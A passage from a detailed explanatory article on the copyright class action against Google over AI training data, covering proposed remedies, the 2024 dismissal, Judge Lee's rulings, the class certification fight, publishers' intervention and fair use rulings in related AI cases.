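Google could reasonably argue that it should pay less. The judge who first handled the Anthropic case ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that the company had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites, so Anthropic was paying for how it got the books. Training on Common Crawl's copies of a pirate site's pages is less damaging than deliberately downloading a pirate library. If the plaintiffs found internal records showing that Google had also deliberately downloaded one, its case would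 be much closer to Anthropic's.

### Could a court have imposed the plan?

The best legal basis for the broader orders was California's Unfair Competition Law. It lets a judge make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unfair business practice, and even appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of a defendant's property. Supporters of the AI Council could argue that an expert panel would be less intrusive than a receiver. Google had also accepted outside supervision before, when it agreed in 2011 to twenty years of independent privacy audits to settle a Federal Trade Commission case over its social network Buzz.

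Supporters could add that nobody else was regulating AI. There was no federal statute on AI safety in 2023, and *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Congress had still "stopped short of regulating the technology" by November 2026. People who believe a product is dangerous cannot always wait for legislation, and American courts have often dealt with new technologies before legislators did.

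But the Unfair Competition Law allows only orders that prevent the unfair practice, which in this case was taking data. Deleting the data or letting people opt out would address that, but if a panel had to approve every new use of Bard, Google could satisfy the panel and carry on scraping. In federal court, each remedy must also redress an injury to the plaintiffs. A limit on machine intelligence would not redress the injury to someone whose restaurant reviews Google copied.

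The statute would also have been a weak basis for the data dividends. It lets private plaintiffs recover money or property they have lost, but not damages, so most of the money would have had to come from the other claims.

A judge would also have struggled to run such a scheme. An injunction has to be specific enough for the defendant to know what it must do, and "reasonable guardrails" is too vague. Judges rely on the evidence the two sides present, and they have no staff to test AI models. A freeze would affect Google's users and competitors, none of whom would be in court. Legislators can at least hear from all of them, and the judge in Clarkson's suit against OpenAI made a similar point in a remark about town halls. The Buzz audits are a weaker precedent than they look, because Google agreed to them and the auditors had no power to block a product.

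These objections seem decisive against the AI Council, at least as a remedy for scraping. They are much weaker against the orders about data, which a judge could probably have revised to be workable if the plaintiffs had proved their case.

Others have since asked courts for more. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to bar the companies from further developing their most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on the Unfair Competition Law, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports, but use it differently from the *J.L.* plaintiffs by arguing that developing such systems is itself unlawful. If they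 proved this, an order to stop would follow directly.

The nonprofits still face the objection about what judges are competent to decide, and as private plaintiffs they must show that they lost money or property of their own. State governments generally don't have to show such a loss. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which is close to what the *J.L.* plaintiffs wanted from their council. Claims Journal reported in mid-November that the request was still pending. Florida got something like a freeze without a ruling, since OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

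### What the plaintiffs have asked for since December 2024

The December 2024 complaint, *In Re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, leaves out the freeze, the AI Council and the data dividends. The plaintiffs now ask for the usual remedies for copyright infringement: statutory damages or actual damages and profits, an injunction, interest and legal costs. They no longer make a claim about copyright management information, so the separate range of damages for that claim does not apply.

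The plaintiffs have also narrowed the class to people who registered their works before Google used them, which broadly matches the rule for statutory damages. They allege that Google infringed "millions" of registered works. If they won, Google would owe at least $750 per work, or $750 million for every million works, so even the minimum could exceed Anthropic's settlement.

The plaintiffs' new requests include an order for the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of all infringing copies, which could be more drastic than the freeze. If a judge accepted their argument that a trained model contains such copies, the order could cover Gemini and Imagen as well as the datasets. The Copyright Act allows judges to order destruction but does not require it, and a judge might well prefer to have Google pay for a licence rather than destroy a product that many people use.

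## What did the court decide, and what is left of the case?

In June 2024 a judge dismissed the complaint because of how the lawyers had written it, and they then limited the case to copyright. The court therefore never decided whether scraping personal data invades privacy or amounts to theft. Judge Eumi Lee has since let the copyright case proceed against Google, but she has not yet decided whether a handful of authors and artists may represent everyone else whose work Google used.

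### The dismissal of June 2024

The reason for the dismissal came from another case, *Cousart v. OpenAI*. Clarkson Law Firm and Morgan & Morgan, a large personal-injury firm, also represented the plaintiffs in that case, who were suing OpenAI and Microsoft over personal data used to train ChatGPT. On 24 May 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed their 204-page complaint in a two-page order, as Brittain (2024) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*. Chhabria wrote that the complaint's length and "unnecessary and distracting allegations" made it nearly impossible to tell whether the legal claims were adequate. The complaint spent more than three pages on copyright, for example, without making a copyright claim. He also objected to its "policy grievances" and reminded the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". He let them file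 a new complaint.

On 6 June, according to Law360's *J. L. et al v. Alphabet Inc. et al*, Judge Martínez-Olguín dismissed the Google complaint, which the plaintiffs had already amended once. She cited "the concerns expressed by Judge Chhabria" and the overlap between the two cases in plaintiffs, lawyers and claims, as quoted in *Judge grants Google's motion to dismiss complaint of Jill Leovy*, a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. She gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend the complaint again.

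Google won the motion, but not on its lawyers' arguments. Judge Martínez-Olguín did not hold that people lose their privacy in public posts, that nobody owns personal data, or that copyright law overrides the property claims. Her ruling therefore does not support the view that scraping is lawful. Her permission to amend the complaint does not suggest that she thought the claims were good, either.

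The plaintiffs filed their second amended complaint on 27 June, the court's deadline. It still described scraped data and "vast troves" of users' private information, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs file second amended US complaint in copyright case over Google AI* (2024), but the only violation MLex's summary mentions is of copyright. By September, according to Law360's *Google, Author Wrap Briefing On Dismissal Of Trimmed AI Copyright Suit* (2024), the dispute was between Google and a single author. In the June complaint, the lawyers therefore seem to have dropped the privacy and property claims, along with the other plaintiffs. Of the original eight, only Jill Leovy is still in the case.

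This was a sensible choice for the lawyers because copyright preemption did not threaten Leovy's infringement claim, and she could ask for statutory damages. It left the ordinary internet users with nothing, though no court had ruled against them. They could in principle sue again if the deadlines have not passed.

### The merger with the artists' case

The photographer Jingna Zhang and other visual artists had sued Google separately on 26 April 2024. The court combined their suit, *Zhang v. Google*, with Leovy's under Judge Lee in San Jose, and the two groups filed the consolidated complaint on 20 December. The ten plaintiffs were Steve Almond, Sarah Andersen, Burl Barer, Jessica Fink, Kirsten Hubbard, Hope Larson, Mike Lemos, Leovy, Connie McLennan and Zhang. They accused Google of direct infringement and Alphabet, which they had brought back as a defendant, of vicarious infringement.

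The artists had better evidence than the authors. In the *Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, their lawyers say that the artists' pictures appear in LAION-400M, a public list of about 400 million image links with captions. The list doesn't contain the images themselves, so a developer has to download them before training on them. Google had said in 2022 that it used LAION-400M for the first version of Imagen. This makes a fairly direct case that Google copied particular pictures, whereas the authors could only point to pirate sites that offered their books.

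The evidence is thinner for later versions of Imagen. The lawyers allege that Google "likely" trained Imagen 2 on LAION-5B, a list about 14 times as long, partly because Google employed an engineer who had helped create the list.

### Judge Lee's rulings of 2025

Google first challenged the definition of the class. The plaintiffs had limited it to people whose rights Google had "infringed", and on 21 April 2025 Lee struck out that definition because it created a "fail-safe" class, which people can belong to only if they win.

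Suppose a novelist learns that Google trained Gemini on her book. Under the plaintiffs' definition, she cannot know whether she is in the class until the court decides whether the training infringed copyright. If a jury finds infringement, she is a member and collects her share. If it finds fair use, the class has no members for the verdict to bind, so she can sue Google again over the same training.

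Lee told the plaintiffs how to fix this, using wording they had proposed themselves. The new class would cover anyone in the United States who owned a US copyright in a work Google had used for training. Membership would now depend on "objective criteria", as Lee put it in a passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee strikes fail-safe class allegations v. Google in AI lawsuit* (2025), so the novelist would be in the class whether she won or lost.

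On 11 September 2025 Lee ruled on Google's motion to dismiss. She found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged infringement for six of the sixteen models they had named. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee dismisses some infringement claims by visual creators on some models* (2025) gives both lists from her order:

- **Claims allowed:** PaLM, GLaM, LaMDA, Bard, Gemini and Imagen.
- **Claims dismissed:** Codey, Chirp, Veo, MedLM, LearnLM, SecLM, Gemma, CodeGemma, RecurrentGemma and PaliGemma.

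The plaintiffs had mentioned the ten dismissed models only once, in what Lee called a list of apparently "every generative AI model that Google has ever developed". Law360's *Artists Want Google To Produce AI Datasets In Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that they had not alleged that Google trained any of the ten on their works. Lee dismissed those claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring them again. The dismissal does not mean that Google trained these models on different material. Google has said that it built Gemma, for example, from the same research and technology as Gemini.

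Lee also dismissed Alphabet, because the plaintiffs had not shown that it had the "practical ability" to control the alleged infringement, and owning Google was not enough. This left only the direct infringement claim against Google LLC.

### The dispute over class certification

The money at stake depends mostly on class certification. The ten plaintiffs identified at least 31 works in the consolidated complaint. If a jury awarded the maximum of $150,000 for each of those 31, Google would pay less than $5 million, a small fraction of what it could owe to a class.

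To certify a class for damages, Lee has to find that the questions its members share outweigh those that differ between them, and that a class action is better than separate suits. The plaintiffs asked her to certify a class on 15 October 2025, but they also changed the class definition again.

| Date | Who would be in the class |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | People in the US who registered works before Google used them and whose rights Google infringed |
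| April 2025 | People in the US who owned a US copyright in any work Google used for training |
| October 2025 | Owners of registered books, in one class, and owners of registered images, in another |

The plaintiffs' lead lawyers, Lesley Weaver and Joseph Saveri, set out the new classes in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (2025). The Books Class covers works with an ISBN, the standard identifying number for books. The Images Class covers drawings, paintings, photographs and other flat pictures that Google used for Imagen or Gemini. In both classes, the owner must have registered the work either within three months of publication, or within five years of publication and before Google trained on it. The five-year limit helps the plaintiffs because courts presume that the facts in a registration made within that time are correct, including who owns the work.

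There are also three subclasses, based on where Google got the books. One is for pirated books, and the lawyers redacted the sources of the other two in the public version. They proposed eight of the ten plaintiffs as representatives, leaving out Hubbard and Lemos.

Bloomberg Law's *Google Asks to Strike Class Allegations from AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Google asked Lee to punish the plaintiffs for "class-litigation-by-ambush", saying that the new classes differed "wildly" from the complaint. The change was large, as the new classes were narrower than the April version in excluding unregistered works but broader in dropping the requirement to live in the United States. Lee's rules required the plaintiffs to discuss the matter with Google first, and she later said she was "troubled" that they had not.

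The two sides argued certification before her for four hours on 20 February 2026. Courthouse News Service's *Authors, illustrators push for copyright owner class in case against Google AI* (2026) describes the hearing. Google's lawyer, David Kramer, made two main arguments for examining the works one at a time:

- **Licences.** People who upload material to Google's services agree to terms that, according to Kramer, let Google use it to develop and improve those services. One illustrator may have licensed her pictures to Google this way while another has not.
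- **Ownership.** Kramer said that Hope Larson did not own the cover image of her graphic novel *Chiggers*. She had also admitted that another of her titles was a "work for hire", which belongs to whoever commissioned it.

The ownership argument is fairly strong. Lawyers choose class representatives carefully, so if one of the eight was wrong about what she owned, many members of a much larger class probably are too. The licence argument is more mixed. Lee could decide once, for everyone, whether Google's standard terms cover AI training, and she said their wording had "set me on my heels". But if she decided they do, someone would still have to find out who uploaded what, and whether the uploader had the right to license it.

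The plaintiffs replied that Google had copied all the works in the same automated way, so one trial could settle whether it had copied them, whether it knew this was wrong, and whether it had a fair use defence. In their motion, they wrote that each element of the claim "turns on Google's conduct, not the conduct of any individual class member". They also said most owners could never afford to sue alone.

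According to its September 2025 filing, Google agreed not to dispute, for the purposes of class certification, that the named plaintiffs' works were in its training data. That does not help to identify the other class members. Kramer said Google kept no list of the individual works it had used to train Gemini. Weaver answered that this made no sense, because Google was "keeping track of what is in the recipe". It would be unfair for a company to avoid a class action by keeping poor records, but the plaintiffs still need a workable way to determine who belongs to the class.

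Legal scholars also disagree about such classes. Chang, writing in New York University's *Journal of Intellectual Property and Entertainment Law*, argues that courts would have to determine for each work whether the developer used it and whether its owner suffered harm. In the same journal, Nguyen and Porter say that claims about training are well suited to class actions, and that creators must act as a group to negotiate with companies worth billions.

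The closest precedent is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California certified a class in July 2025. He wrote in the *Order on Class Certification* that it would be "straightforward to prove the classwide wrong done". Anthropic had downloaded two known pirate libraries with usable catalogues, so the lawyers could list the books. Alsup refused to include a third collection, Books3, because its records were too poor.

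Weaver and Saveri evidently learned from this, since their Books Class uses nearly the same registration rules as Alsup's class. By his reasoning, it has a better chance than the Images Class. A book can be matched to a catalogue by its ISBN, but a picture has no such number and may appear on hundreds of web pages without its maker's name.

As a fallback, the plaintiffs asked Lee to certify only the elements of the copyright claim. One trial could then decide the questions about Google's conduct, and copyright owners would prove the rest of their claims separately.

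Lee did not rule at the hearing, and she does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, more than nine months later. Before the hearing, she had paused discovery until her decision, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In re Google Generative AI Litigation*.

### The publishers and the textbook authors

In January 2026, the publishers Cengage and Hachette asked to join the case as intervenors so that they could represent publishers in the class. They said in their *Reply ISO Motion to Intervene* (2026) that the threat to their interests had become clear only when the case reached class certification. Google objected that the publishers had waited two and a half years and that their lawyers had been citing the case since January 2024.

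Lee was sceptical too. The publishers' lawyer conceded at the February hearing that, without a certified class, the case "probably isn't the lane for publishers". Lee replied that it sounded "like you're hedging your bets again", according to Google's filing of 14 July 2026.

On 10 July 2026 the publishers filed their own proposed class action against Google in New York. Their fellow plaintiffs include the academic publisher Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow. Beyond the claims about training, the plaintiffs accuse Google of copying works from Google Books and its other services, scraping more from the web, and removing copyright management information.

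In August Judge Lee let the publishers withdraw their request to intervene and refused to make them pay Google's legal fees. But she criticised them for filing "3,000 miles away" and expected the tactic to waste the courts' time (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Lee denies attorneys' fee to Google after Cengage, Hachette withdraw motion*, 2026).

Google told Lee in July that the New York suit proved copyright owners could protect themselves without a class action in California. In its *Reply in Support of Request for Pre-Motion Conference* (2026), Google then asked the New York judge to send the suit to Lee, because it overlapped with her case and risked "duplicate work and inconsistent judgments". These positions are not strictly contradictory, since Google wants the New York case moved rather than ended. But Google's complaints about duplication strengthen the plaintiffs' argument for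 dealing with everyone's claims at once.

On 28 September 2026, seven textbook authors also asked to join the California case and lead a subclass of their own. PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026) summarises the responses that Google and the existing plaintiffs' lawyers filed on 19 October. The plaintiffs' lawyers would accept a separate, related complaint but oppose any change in who leads the case. They say the Books Class already includes textbook authors as "beneficial owners", a term that covers authors who have signed over a copyright in return for royalties. Google called the request "too little, too late", and said the authors' points about textbooks supported its own view that ownership and licensing must be proved work by work. Lee will hear the motion on 6 January 2027.

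Alphabet told investors in its quarterly report of 29 October 2026 that Google is "and will continue to be" subject to claims over AI training. In its last annual report, it had used the word "may". Alphabet set aside no money for these claims, according to PayAuthors' *Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic tell investors the AI copyright claims are* (2026).

### Fair use rulings in other AI cases

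Lee has not yet ruled on fair use, Google's main defence. Two other judges in her district ruled on it in separate cases within days of each other in June 2025, and both rulings mostly favoured the AI companies.

In *Bartz*, Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use because it was highly "transformative", meaning it served a very different purpose from the original. He compared the model to a person who reads books to learn to write. But he held that this did not justify Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books.

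In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Chhabria, the judge who had dismissed *Cousart*, ruled against thirteen authors because they had offered almost no evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He added that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He was mainly concerned that AI could flood the market with cheap competing books, an argument Alsup had rejected.

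The companies have sometimes lost. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defence for training a legal search tool on summaries from Westlaw, a rival service. But the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, according to the Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

None of these rulings binds Lee. If she follows Alsup, much will depend on where Google got its books. Google says it acquired them legitimately, according to MLex's *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case*, but the plaintiffs have a subclass for pirated books. Books that Google scanned for its search engine would raise a different problem, because the 2015 ruling in its favour did not cover using the scans to train AI.

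If Lee follows Chhabria, the plaintiffs will need better evidence of market harm than the *Kadrey* plaintiffs had. The consolidated complaint against Google lists unpaid licence fees first, but both Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for AI training as market harm. The plaintiffs also allege that Google has depressed the market for writing and illustration, which is closer to what Chhabria had in mind. They would have to show that Gemini's output competes with their books.

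The three rulings give the artists less guidance, because none involved an image generator. But the artists may find market harm easier to prove than the authors do, because an image generator can produce an illustration in seconds for someone who might otherwise have hired an illustrator.
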